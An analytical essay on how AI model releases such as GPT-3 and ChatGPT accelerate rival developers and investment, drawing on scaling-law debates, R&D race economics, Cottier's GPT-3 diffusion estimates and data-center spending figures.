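# How AI demonstrations, investment surges and competitor responses bring advanced AI forward

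## The direct and indirect costs of scaling early

Scaling means improving AI by training larger models with more computing power and data, and it works predictably enough that companies plan around it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) recounts how several of the AI company's founders worked out "scaling laws" in 2019, which showed that a developer could make a model better just by making it larger and training it on more data. Computing power for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and training still cost far less than a project like the Hubble Space Telescope. A developer with enough money could have a better model sooner than others expected, so the date of the next advance came to depend partly on how much developers chose to spend.

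That choice affects timelines and takeoff. Timelines are how long AI will take to reach a given level, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is generally smarter than humans. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from clearly useful to far beyond human ability. Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures one version of takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that crossing this gap takes 10,000 times more effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

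The timeline cost of an action is how much sooner it makes advanced AI arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), calls this "burning timeline". Forecasters on Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043, but a year later they expected it in 2031. Alexander suspected that they had overreacted, but the new date would leave eight years instead of twenty for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend.

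### The case for paying the cost

The best-known defense of scaling early is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, written by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in February 2023. It argues that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one, because people and institutions can adjust to each system while the stakes are fairly low. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", partly because shorter timelines would leave "less of a compute overhang". That sentence drew particular attention in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

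A compute or hardware overhang is computing power that already exists, or that someone could quickly buy, but that nobody yet uses for the most capable AI. *Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses an older, narrower sense in which the machines to run many powerful systems exist before the software does, so the first such system is soon followed by many more. *Taboo compute overhang* reports several different answers from friends asked what the term meant, and suggests asking how far developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. The worry is that if developers hold back while chips get cheaper, the first to stop holding back can jump several sizes at once. If they always train near the limit of what they can afford, each increase has to wait for more chips, so the increases stay small.

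Hadshar and Lintz (2023) wrote the fullest version of the argument, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, though neither worked at OpenAI or fully accepted the conclusion. They argue that a slow takeoff without jumps is safer because regulators can keep up and researchers can use each generation of models to help align the next. They think such a takeoff is more likely if it starts soon, because in 2023 the leading developers were few, Western and mostly willing to admit the danger, and the overhang was plausibly small. They also consider time during takeoff more useful than time before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and governments tend to regulate what they have already seen. The argument also requires that the path be survivable, which depends on how hard alignment is. Hadshar and Lintz concede that long timelines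 with an equally slow takeoff would be better still, but they doubt that waiting would lead to that outcome.

Scaling early removes L months before takeoff and adds G months during it. If one month during takeoff is as valuable as v earlier months, scaling early is a net benefit when v × G is larger than L. Two commenters on the post gave estimates, both without data. One guessed that a pause gains six months now and loses three later, which puts the break-even value of v at 2. The other thought takeoff time was ten times as valuable for alignment research.

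Critics mostly dispute G. One commenter objected that takeoff speed depends mainly on the technology, so companies can choose to hurry but not to have a slow takeoff. A LessWrong reader pointed out that if AGI came very soon, developers would still have plenty of room to spend more, which looks like a large overhang. Alexander doubted that a developer could keep the lead it had paid for, because several rivals had models comparable to OpenAI's language and image models within months.

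Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the hardware overhang argument for scaling early in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect threshold effects, in which even an AI that needs much of the world's computing power could soon find far more efficient designs. The hardware used to train an AI can also run many copies of it once training ends. They argue that growing AIs sooner does not teach anyone to align them, and that Altman's later rush to build more computing hardware showed the overhang argument to be a hollow excuse.

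The feared jump also has little precedent. Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) and found one case, the land speed record, in which an outside event stopped progress and faster growth followed. The record stalled around the Second World War and rose quickly in the 1960s once drivers could get jet engines, but it did not quite return to its old trend.

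*Against "argument from overhang risk"* gives a reason to expect the same of AI, because a pause would reduce demand for chips, research and staff together, leaving less of each available when it ended. A commenter replied with a calculation for a three-year pause on only the largest training runs. Three chip generations, each four times better than the last, give a factor of 64; better algorithms give perhaps another 64; and willingness to spend, doubling yearly, gives 8. The product is about 32,000. That figure depends on chips and algorithms continuing to improve, and budgets continuing to grow, while the largest runs are paused. Video games and the running of existing models would keep up some demand for chips, but probably not all of it.

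Coordination has also proved harder than the 2023 argument needed it to be. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, and that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling the idea of racing at all costs "absurd". The developers recognize the danger, as Hadshar and Lintz hoped, but none of them thinks it can slow down alone.

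### What a developer's own computing leaves out

L has two parts. The direct cost is how much sooner advanced AI arrives because of a developer's own computing and research, if everyone else carries on as planned. The indirect cost is how much sooner still it arrives because other people respond by investing, hiring, founding rival programs or releasing their own models earlier. New money that investors give the developer because of its demonstration is also part of the indirect cost, since the investors changed their plans.

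A developer that looks only at its own training runs can underestimate the harm it does by scaling early, because its share of the world's AI research may be small while its audience is very large. Suppose someone catches three trout in a quiet, well-stocked lake and posts a photograph. Three fish make no difference to the lake, but forty people see the photograph, and by the end of the summer the trout are nearly gone, years before they would have been. The first angler could sincerely believe they had done almost no harm if they counted only their own catch.

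Leaving out indirect costs can reverse the verdict on scaling early. In a hypothetical example, scaling early has a direct cost of two months but adds three months to takeoff, each worth two ordinary months. The benefit is equivalent to six months, which exceeds the direct cost. An indirect cost of six months would raise the total cost to eight months, making scaling early a net loss unless the early rush of spending also softens later shocks.

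A large indirect cost is also hard to reconcile with a large overhang. The overhang argument is strongest if chips and researchers accumulate whether or not anyone shows an impressive model. If demonstrations attract the chips and researchers, then holding back leaves fewer of both, and scaling early uses up an overhang that it helped to create. Money is different, since investors who become interested late could still spend a great deal at once.

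OpenAI knew about the problem. Altman's statement listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. A month later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used the term "acceleration risk" for racing that lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and shortens timelines, and gave it as one reason OpenAI spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4. One reader in the LessWrong discussion remarked that this concern fits poorly with a preference for short timelines. Another thought ChatGPT had sped up the race and made coordination worse, which would damage both halves of the bargain.

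### From a demonstration to an earlier date

The indirect cost of scaling early arises in four steps. A demonstration changes what investors, researchers, rivals and governments believe AI can do. Those beliefs shift funding, people and rivals' plans. These shifts lead to more computing power and research, and advanced AI then arrives earlier than it would have. The effect can shrink or grow at each step, and losses compound. If each step passed on half of the effect, a sixteenth would remain.

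A demonstration changes people's beliefs only to the extent that it surprises them. A result that specialists expected, in a paper that few others read, may change very little. A product that anyone can try can change beliefs more, and OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that a quiet launch has only a limited effect when a new ability is easy to access. The change in belief can also work against the developer. Zach Stein-Perlman notes in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) that frightening abilities could lead governments to restrict AI or companies to restrain themselves.

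Heninger argues that young technologies depend on hype to attract venture capital and talent; once beliefs have changed, investors can switch fields quickly, while students and researchers take years. The added investment speeds up AI development less if the money would have come anyway, which is an open question for the spending that followed ChatGPT, or if it goes into products built on existing models. It has a larger effect if the newcomers become competitors. In the LessWrong thread *How much total investment do you think there is in AI in 2023?*, Oliver Habryka worried about ChatGPT partly because it would increase the number of actors, with further indirect effects on timelines.

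Economic theory gives that worry some support. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build AGI. In the model, more firms mean faster development and a higher chance of harm, as Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The model doesn't estimate how many months sooner AGI would arrive. A new competitor can affect the race without leading it. One respondent to the forum question *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* answered "at least a little", reasoning that Anthropic's presence pushes OpenAI to release products sooner and with less care.

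The new money then has to buy computing power, and there are physical limits on how fast anyone can build chips and data centers. In the short run, some of the money only raises chip prices. Over several years, high demand leads companies to build more factories, so these limits may delay the effect of the investment more than they reduce it.

In the last step, rivals lose some of the benefit by repeating each other's work, but feedback loops add to it. Better AI tools speed up research, revenue pays for larger models, and exciting systems attract more researchers, who build the next exciting system. Stein-Perlman, who lists these loops, judges that they speed up progress on balance, even after allowing for a possible backlash.

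### Compared with what?

An estimate of months lost is the difference between two dates, at most one of which actually occurs. The other comes from a counterfactual, a guess at what would have happened without the action. For a new model, there are at least three possible counterfactuals: the developer never builds it, builds it but keeps it private, or releases it some months later.

How far a release brings advanced AI forward depends on the alternative it is compared with, as some invented dates show. Suppose advanced AI arrives in May 2034 if the developer releases its model at once, in July 2034 if it releases the model five months late, in November 2034 if it keeps the model private, and in January 2035 if it never builds it. The direct cost is two months, the difference between never building the model and keeping it private. The indirect cost is six months, the difference between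 keeping it private and releasing it at once. Analysts who agree on all four dates could therefore say that the immediate release brings advanced AI forward by eight months compared with never building the model, six compared with keeping it private, or two compared with releasing it late.

In practice, if a developer had never built its model, its staff and chips would have gone into something else, and a rival might have built a similar model soon afterward. Keeping a model private does not remove the whole indirect cost, since employees talk and change jobs. It may also slow the developer, which earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell. But developers learn from training as well as from release, as Stein-Perlman points out, so a developer that keeps its model private still learns how to build a stronger one.

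Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By then ChatGPT was out, so deploying Claude revealed less about what AI could do than it would have earlier.

The nearest thing to a test of later release is a set of forecasts about GPT-4. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records and asked them how changes to the launch would affect acceleration. They predicted that a further six-month delay would reduce it, and so would quieter publicity. OpenAI reported the direction of these effects but not their size in months, and called its forecasting method experimental. The delay's effect would have been close to zero if a rival had shown the same abilities first, and up to about six months if everyone had waited for GPT-4 before responding.

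## How a demonstration changes what other developers attempt: the case of GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Google and its sister company DeepMind had the means to build something similar but had not done so, apparently because few people there were sure that such an expensive model would be worth the money. GPT-3 gave them evidence that it would. This is one of the few cases in which anyone has tried to estimate how much a demonstration sped up rivals' work.

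### A rival's success as evidence

Suppose a laboratory is considering a training program that would cost $50 million. If scaling works, the model will be worth $150 million to the laboratory; otherwise it will be worth nothing. The program makes sense to fund only if the chance of success is at least one in three. The laboratory puts the chance at 20%, which makes the model's expected value $30 million, so it spends its money on something else.

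A rival then trains a model of that size, and the model does impressive things. The laboratory reckons that it had a 90% chance of seeing such a result if scaling pays off. It had a 10% chance of seeing the same thing even if scaling doesn't pay off, since the rival might have been lucky or might have picked flattering examples. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that scaling pays off:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

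The expected value is now about $104 million, roughly twice the cost, and the laboratory goes ahead. It has the same chips and staff as before, and it may know nothing about how the rival built its model.

With these numbers, the rival's success changes the decision of any laboratory that started out between about 5% and 33% confident that scaling pays off. A laboratory that started at 60% would already be training a model, and one that started at 2% would rise to about 16% and still decline. So the effect depends on how many developers have the money but not quite enough confidence, and on how convincing the result is. If an equally impressive result had a 40% chance of appearing even when scaling doesn't pay off, the laboratory in the example would end up at 36%, barely enough to proceed.

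In *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, Hussain models a research race in which no firm knows whether the goal is achievable, and finds that a firm's effort equals the effort it would make if it were certain the goal was achievable, multiplied by the probability it assigns to that. By this rule, the laboratory would work about three and a half times as hard if its probability rose from 20% to 69%. This stretches the model somewhat, because Hussain's race ends with the first success, and until then the firms only grow more pessimistic. Hussain also finds that when entering the race has a fixed cost, firms join only if they are confident enough initially. A demonstration can therefore bring in new competitors as well as make existing ones work harder.

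A demonstration can change what others attempt even if it is unsound. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced energy from nuclear fusion at room temperature. According to Hussain, they had run a single experiment and hurried to announce it because of rumors that an Italian team was close. Many laboratories tried to repeat the result, most failed, and research on cold fusion dwindled. With GPT-3, by contrast, outsiders could soon try the model themselves, and later models confirmed the benefits of scale.

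### When a rival's lead discourages

A rival's success is also bad news, since the rival is now ahead. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, models both effects. The firms in the model don't know the hazard rate, which is the chance of making the discovery in a given stretch of time. When one firm completes an intermediate stage, the others become less likely to win, but they also learn that the project may be easier than they feared. Choi sums up this reaction as "If you can do that, why not me?" The other firms speed up or slow down depending on which effect is larger. Choi suggests this may help explain why firms sometimes shelve their own innovations, since keeping quiet gives rivals no encouragement.

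Older models assumed that the project was feasible, so a rival's progress held no good news for a follower and could only reduce its prospects. In a 1983 model by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, which Hussain uses as a contrast, the follower drops out as soon as the leader gets even slightly ahead. Uncertainty about feasibility can reverse this result, but so can other assumptions. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, lets firms build up knowledge as they work, and finds that under some conditions the firm that is behind tries to catch up.

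In the example, the laboratory at 69% would still fund its program unless coming second cut the value of a successful model from $150 million to less than about $72 million. That could easily happen in a patent race, where the winner takes everything. But several companies can sell similar language models at the same time, and a company that starts late can still end up with the better product, so discouragement is probably weaker in AI than in the classic models.

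Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, describe another incentive, which affects the pioneer before anyone has seen a result. In their model, several players face the same uncertain option and can learn from one another's experiments. This tempts each player to wait while the others experiment. But an "encouragement effect" also leads a player to experiment more now, because others are likely to experiment later and an early result brings their findings sooner. The effect requires that the pioneer's experiment make the others more likely to experiment, and that their findings be useful to the pioneer.

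Both conditions held to some extent after GPT-3. DeepMind later trained Chinchilla, a model that used its training compute more efficiently, and published the method, so OpenAI could read about it too. The method reduced the compute needed to match GPT-3 to about a third of what it had been. A developer that expects competitors to respond with useful published research has one more reason to scale early, although a competitor's discovery helps it less than one by its own researchers would.

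### What happened after GPT-3

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by the research organization Rethink Priorities in late 2022, studied the spread of GPT-3-like models. It examined nine models, including GPT-3 itself, and counted seven as "GPT-3-like". To qualify, a model had to use all its parameters for every prediction and be trained to predict text with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of what GPT-3 took. The other two, the Chinese model PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B from the independent research group EleutherAI, were clearly weaker than GPT-3 but helped show what held other developers back.

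Cottier worked mainly from the developers' own papers and from correspondence with researchers. The most important of these researchers here are Geoffrey Irving, who is listed last on DeepMind's paper about its model Gopher, and Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with large language models. Many of the numbers are Cottier's best guesses. He gave them with 90% intervals, meaning he thought the true value had a 90% chance of falling inside the interval.

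DeepMind finished training Gopher, which was better than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It published nothing about Gopher for another year, so the first comparable model to be announced was HyperClova, from the South Korean company Naver, in May 2021. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, in May 2022. Cottier at first judged OPT-175B about as good as GPT-3, but later added that it was very likely a good deal worse.

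Being convinced that scaling worked did not help developers much if they lacked the means to do it. Money was the largest obstacle, followed by expertise in training such large models. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including trial runs and early experiments, with an interval from $15 million to $130 million. EleutherAI set out to copy GPT-3 but couldn't get enough chips, and its best model used about a sixth as much computing power as GPT-3.

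Cottier also ranked the factors that had made these models easier to develop or more likely to exist. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities came first, sponsored computing power second, and free software for training large models third. The sponsorship included free chips that the cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI and €3 million from French research agencies for training BLOOM, an open model. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips. According to Rethink Priorities, their bottleneck was insight into how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size. Like the laboratory in the example, they could afford the program but didn't believe in it enough.

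OpenAI worded its GPT-3 paper to avoid hype and published it without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. For six weeks afterward, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their later peak. They rose sharply after July 11 and peaked in the week beginning July 19, when people with early access were showing on Twitter that the model could write working software.

Ranking publicity first is still a judgment, and Cottier was very unsure whether the excitement had swayed particular decisions at leading companies. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December, late enough for either the May paper or the July excitement to have influenced the project.

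### How early was GPT-3?

If rivals had been about to build a model like GPT-3, its release could not have sped them up much. So Cottier first used three methods to estimate when experts would have expected a model of that size, given what they knew just before GPT-3 appeared.

Cottier estimated when another model would have reached GPT-3's level by extending the trend in computing power used to train earlier models. He drew five versions of the trend line, which reached that level between 9 and 75 months after GPT-3's publication, with a weighted average of about 25 months. But these lines describe typical models, and people would not have expected the largest model of its day to be typical. Earlier language models had often used ten times the computing power the trend predicted, so he also estimated when a model that far above the trend would have reached GPT-3's level. This was only two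 months after GPT-3. A researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory told him that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early.

| Method | Months early | Weight | Contribution in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in computing power | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
| Upper range of that trend | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
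| Weighted average | | | 10.9 |

Cottier concluded that GPT-3 had come 11 months early, with a 90% interval from 5 to 17 months. He thought the most likely reason was that OpenAI had been willing to spend more on computing than anyone else.

The estimate is fragile. The method Cottier trusted most gives two months, which is outside his interval. The 75-month extrapolation had a weight of only a tenth within its method, but without it the overall figure drops to about nine months. The two trend methods also use the same data, so Cottier acknowledged that the interval should be wider. The researcher's remark was about how far GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories, which is a slightly different question from when they had expected such a model.

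### Six months, give or take a year

Cottier then guessed that knowing about GPT-3 had sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling language models by six months, with a 90% interval from 1 to 18 months. He lowered his estimate from the 11 months partly because Turc had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising, and because interest in large language models had been growing at the leading companies since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning.

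No developer announced a comparable model for about a year after GPT-3, which suggests that GPT-3 influenced what other developers attempted. Meta built OPT-175B in 78 days, including 33 days of training, so a rival close behind OpenAI in May 2020 should have had a model to announce before the following spring. Cottier inferred that most of the competing projects had started after GPT-3. A rival might have held back a similar model because it no longer looked new, but he thought this less likely than not, because a few more months of work would have given the rival something new to publish.

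This argument has two weak points. Meta had better chips and software in 2022 than anyone had in 2020, so a developer in 2020 would have needed more than 78 days. Gopher also existed for a year before the public heard of it, so other developers could have had models they hadn't announced.

Irving told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind. But he also recalled that people there had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, because they wanted to use them in alignment research. GPT-3 seems to have strengthened a plan that DeepMind already had.

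Another reason to doubt a large effect is that the main idea was already public. OpenAI had published its paper on scaling laws in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, and Cottier thought that was just about enough time for a well-prepared team to act on it. This weakens the case that GPT-3 itself mattered, but the scaling-laws paper still counts toward how much OpenAI hurried its rivals, because OpenAI wrote both papers. Cottier guessed that without either paper, it would also have taken six months, again with an interval from 1 to 18, for another developer to find the scaling laws or produce a model like GPT-3. Turc was sure that somebody would have reached the same scale eventually, but couldn't say when, or whether Google would have made it a priority.

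The evidence suggests that GPT-3 probably sped up work on language models at DeepMind and Google, but the size of the speedup is very uncertain. If it was one month, GPT-3 hardly mattered to the two companies, and if it was 18 months, GPT-3 transformed their plans. Even if the six-month estimate is right, it covers only language models at these two companies, so advanced AI may not arrive six months sooner as a result.

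Cottier could not separate the effects of inside knowledge, the paper and the later publicity, which makes it hard to draw lessons about releases. If rivals mostly learned from people who knew about GPT-3 before it came out, keeping it private would have achieved little. If the paper persuaded them, OpenAI could have delayed the effect by publishing later. If they responded to the excitement in July, the decision that mattered was letting outsiders use the model.

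### Diffusion cascades and delays

Developers trying to match GPT-3 needed training software and data as well as the belief that it could be done. Cottier used the term "diffusion cascade" for the way a closed model spreads as other developers publish the pieces needed to rebuild it. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training software, but the chipmaker Nvidia had already published Megatron-LM, a set of training tools that grew out of a model based heavily on GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2. In 2021 Nvidia's researchers described how to use these tools across thousands of chips. Meta, EleutherAI, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and the BLOOM project all built on Nvidia's tools. EleutherAI also assembled and published a large collection of text, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B.

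Cottier rated software tools as the most important part of the cascade, followed by the details of method that accumulate across many papers. He ranked smaller open models and open datasets lower. Developers with the fewest resources benefited most. He estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have saved about two months and Meta about two weeks. Publishing all the settings for a training run, such as how quickly the model adjusts its parameters, would save a follower about 8% of its computing costs, because it would need fewer trial runs.

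Costs can fall enough to change who takes part. Cottier estimated that Meta spent a total of about $6 million on computing for OPT-175B, compared with $49 million for GPT-3. In the example, a program that cost $6 million instead of $50 million would need only a 4% chance of success to be worth funding, instead of 33%, so even a fairly committed skeptic might try it. Most of Meta's saving probably came from better hardware, since its chips could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. The cascade made those chips easier to use well.

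A developer can slow this process by waiting to publish. Cottier guessed that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out, and needed about three of those months to evaluate the model and write it up, which leaves a delay of about four months. By the same reasoning, DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by nine months. Both companies seem to have waited partly to keep powerful models from spreading before they understood the harms. Cottier thought both delays had significantly slowed the spread of such models, but he did not estimate by how much.

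An OpenAI employee was less impressed by the company's delay in publishing the GPT-3 paper, telling the researcher Toby Shevlane "it's months, it doesn't really count". Four months is not trivial if the whole acceleration was about six. But waiting risks letting someone else publish first, which the same employee said made the wait nerve-racking. Cottier thought it plausible that OpenAI could have waited longer and still been first, but he lacked the evidence to be confident.

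DeepMind's longer delay also mattered because Gopher was better than GPT-3. If DeepMind had announced Gopher in early 2021, it would have been a second demonstration that scaling worked, only months after the first.

### Is feasibility still news?

Rivals now match one another much faster. The research organization Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 tests into an index of model capability. GPT-4 led that index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The seven-week figure overstates how quickly competitors catch up, because any increase in score counts, however small, and a company can overtake itself. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1.

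A clearer case of two companies reaching the same capability at about the same time came in April 2026. Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Within weeks, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which completed the attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI could not have planned and trained such a model in that time, so it must have been developing it already. The Decoder reported that the institute saw hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working independently. Two companies making those improvements would both develop hacking skill, whether or not either had seen the other's results.

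Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. From January to May 2026 they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, compared with three months up to October 2025. The four-month gap becomes six if an open model has to outscore the closed one, rather than score close enough that the difference could be chance. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

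Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in hacking skills as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK institute found a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten. The forecasting company FutureSearch cites a US government evaluation that put the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

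Some measurements show the gap growing and others show it shrinking, but in all of them it is far shorter than the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B. The comparison is rough because Meta was copying one model, while the newer figures track general ability or particular skills.

These lags do not show how much demonstrations speed up rivals. A company that matches the leader after six months might have needed a year without the leader's example, or it might have taken six months anyway. Developers may catch up quickly because they learn a great deal from one another, or because they are all following the same path with similar chips and methods. The Mythos case suggests that the leading companies share a path. It is weaker evidence about the followers, who have months to study what the leaders have done.

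GPT-3 showed that scaling works, but another demonstration of this would now change few decisions inside AI companies. A laboratory that is already 95% sure that scaling works will fund its program whether or not a rival's success raises its confidence to about 99%. A rival's success can still settle narrower questions, such as whether a new training method works or whether a run ten times larger than any before it will repay its cost. Much more money depends on the answers now than in 2020.

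Demonstrations can still surprise people outside the companies, who start with less information and often lower expectations. These outsiders include the investors who decide how much money the next model gets. The abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5 may have been a natural next step for the companies that built them, but AISI, the UK institute that tested both, counts them among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen and notes that they prompted international warnings.

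## How much money ChatGPT and later releases drew in

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It showed investors that language models could do useful work for ordinary people, which many AI researchers already believed. Over the next three years, the largest builders of data centers more than doubled their yearly spending. ChatGPT was one of several reasons for the increase, and only part of the money has gone toward making AI more capable.

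### Spending since 2021

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta account for most of the spending on AI data centers. Their capital spending (capex) totaled $416 billion in 2025, according to Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* on the blog Platformonomics. Capex covers long-lasting assets such as land, buildings and servers, and Fitzgerald includes servers that the companies pay for over time through finance leases. By late October 2026, the four were planning to spend $720 billion to $740 billion that year (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

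Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks private investment, including venture capital, in AI companies, such as OpenAI, that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

| Year | Capital spending by the four companies, in billions of dollars | Private investment in AI companies, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 143 | 145 |
| 2022 | 159 | 113 |
| 2023 | 155 | 104 |
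| 2024 | 251 | 151 |
| 2025 | 416 | 345 |
| 2026 | 720 to 740 (planned) | not yet known |

The capital spending figure for 2021 combines $124 billion for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2022), with about $19 billion for Meta. The Meta figure is calculated from the 2023 edition, which reports that the company spent $32 billion in 2022, 67% more than in 2021. The four companies spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026. They spent over $210 billion of that in the third quarter, 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025.

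Adding the two columns would count some money twice. If investors give an AI company $1 billion and it rents computers from Amazon, Amazon may use the rent to buy more chips.

Capital spending is also an imperfect measure of spending on AI. It includes Amazon's warehouses, for example, and only $96.5 billion of the $134.7 billion that Amazon spent in 2025 went to its cloud business. It also leaves out data centers that companies rent, as *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note from the US Federal Reserve, points out. Published totals differ too. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives a total of only $381 billion for 2025, even though it adds a fifth company, Oracle. Its total is lower partly because it uses fiscal years that end in May or June for Oracle and Microsoft. Stanford HAI reports more than $150 billion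 of capital spending by Google in 2025, but Google's own accounts support Fitzgerald's figure of $91.5 billion.

The build-out is now large enough to show up in national statistics. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Juniewicz (2026) estimates that investment in computing infrastructure of all kinds averaged about 0.7% of US GDP from 2015 to 2022 and was 1.4% or 1.5% in the first quarter of 2026, depending on the version of the estimate. AI alone accounted for about 0.8% of GDP that quarter. These figures leave out data centers that American companies build abroad. Wachter and Wachter find that the five companies' worldwide spending rose from the equivalent of 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 to 1.2% in 2025. They expect it to reach 2.4% in 2026, well above the 1.5% that the telecommunications boom reached in the late 1990s.

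### From new users to new data centers

ChatGPT's quick popularity seems to have surprised OpenAI, which released it mainly to avoid being upstaged, according to Willison's note on *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, an article in The New York Times. A widely repeated estimate gave ChatGPT 100 million users after two months. The Times reported more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day, citing two people with knowledge of the figures. Willison found the lower user count much more reliable because the higher one came from SimilarWeb, which estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions.

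Either estimate could fit the number of visits. Five million visits a day is about 150 million a month, which averages five per person for 30 million users or one and a half for 100 million. The two estimates may also define a user differently. But even 30 million users in two months was enough to show investors that a language model could be a mass-market product. By August 2025, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, according to Epoch AI (2025).

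Companies that ordered chips in 2023 were betting on future customers. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about tenfold between early 2024 and the late summer of 2025, which was too late to explain those orders.

Stock prices can respond to expectations about AI within days. During the first rally, UCLA Anderson Review noted that Nvidia's stock had gained 150% since ChatGPT's release and Meta's 142%. But a higher share price doesn't pay for data centers, and Meta cut its capital spending in 2023 even as its shares rose.

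Chip orders followed within months. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But the four companies' total capital spending fell slightly that year because they were cutting back elsewhere. According to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2024), Microsoft, which ran ChatGPT on its computers, spent 45% more than in 2022, Google spent 2% more, and Amazon's cloud business spent 10% less, its first decline.

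New data centers take the longest because companies need land, permits, scarce components and a grid connection. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) describes the spending of 2024 as years in the making. Despite an internal "Code Red", Google did not build much faster until more than a year after ChatGPT came out. Installing finished chips also takes time. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to get new hardware running in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year.

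These delays make it hard to measure a release's effect from yearly totals. The 2023 figures probably understate how much ChatGPT changed companies' plans, and the 2024 figures include some projects that companies had begun before its release.

### What ChatGPT caused

Researchers use event studies to try to isolate the effect of news by looking at share prices just after it. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) estimated how much of each company's work generative AI could affect, based on its employees' jobs. A hypothetical portfolio that bought shares in the most exposed companies and bet against the least exposed earned 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. A later version, *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), reports returns of 0.44% a day, or about 4.5% compounded over ten trading days.

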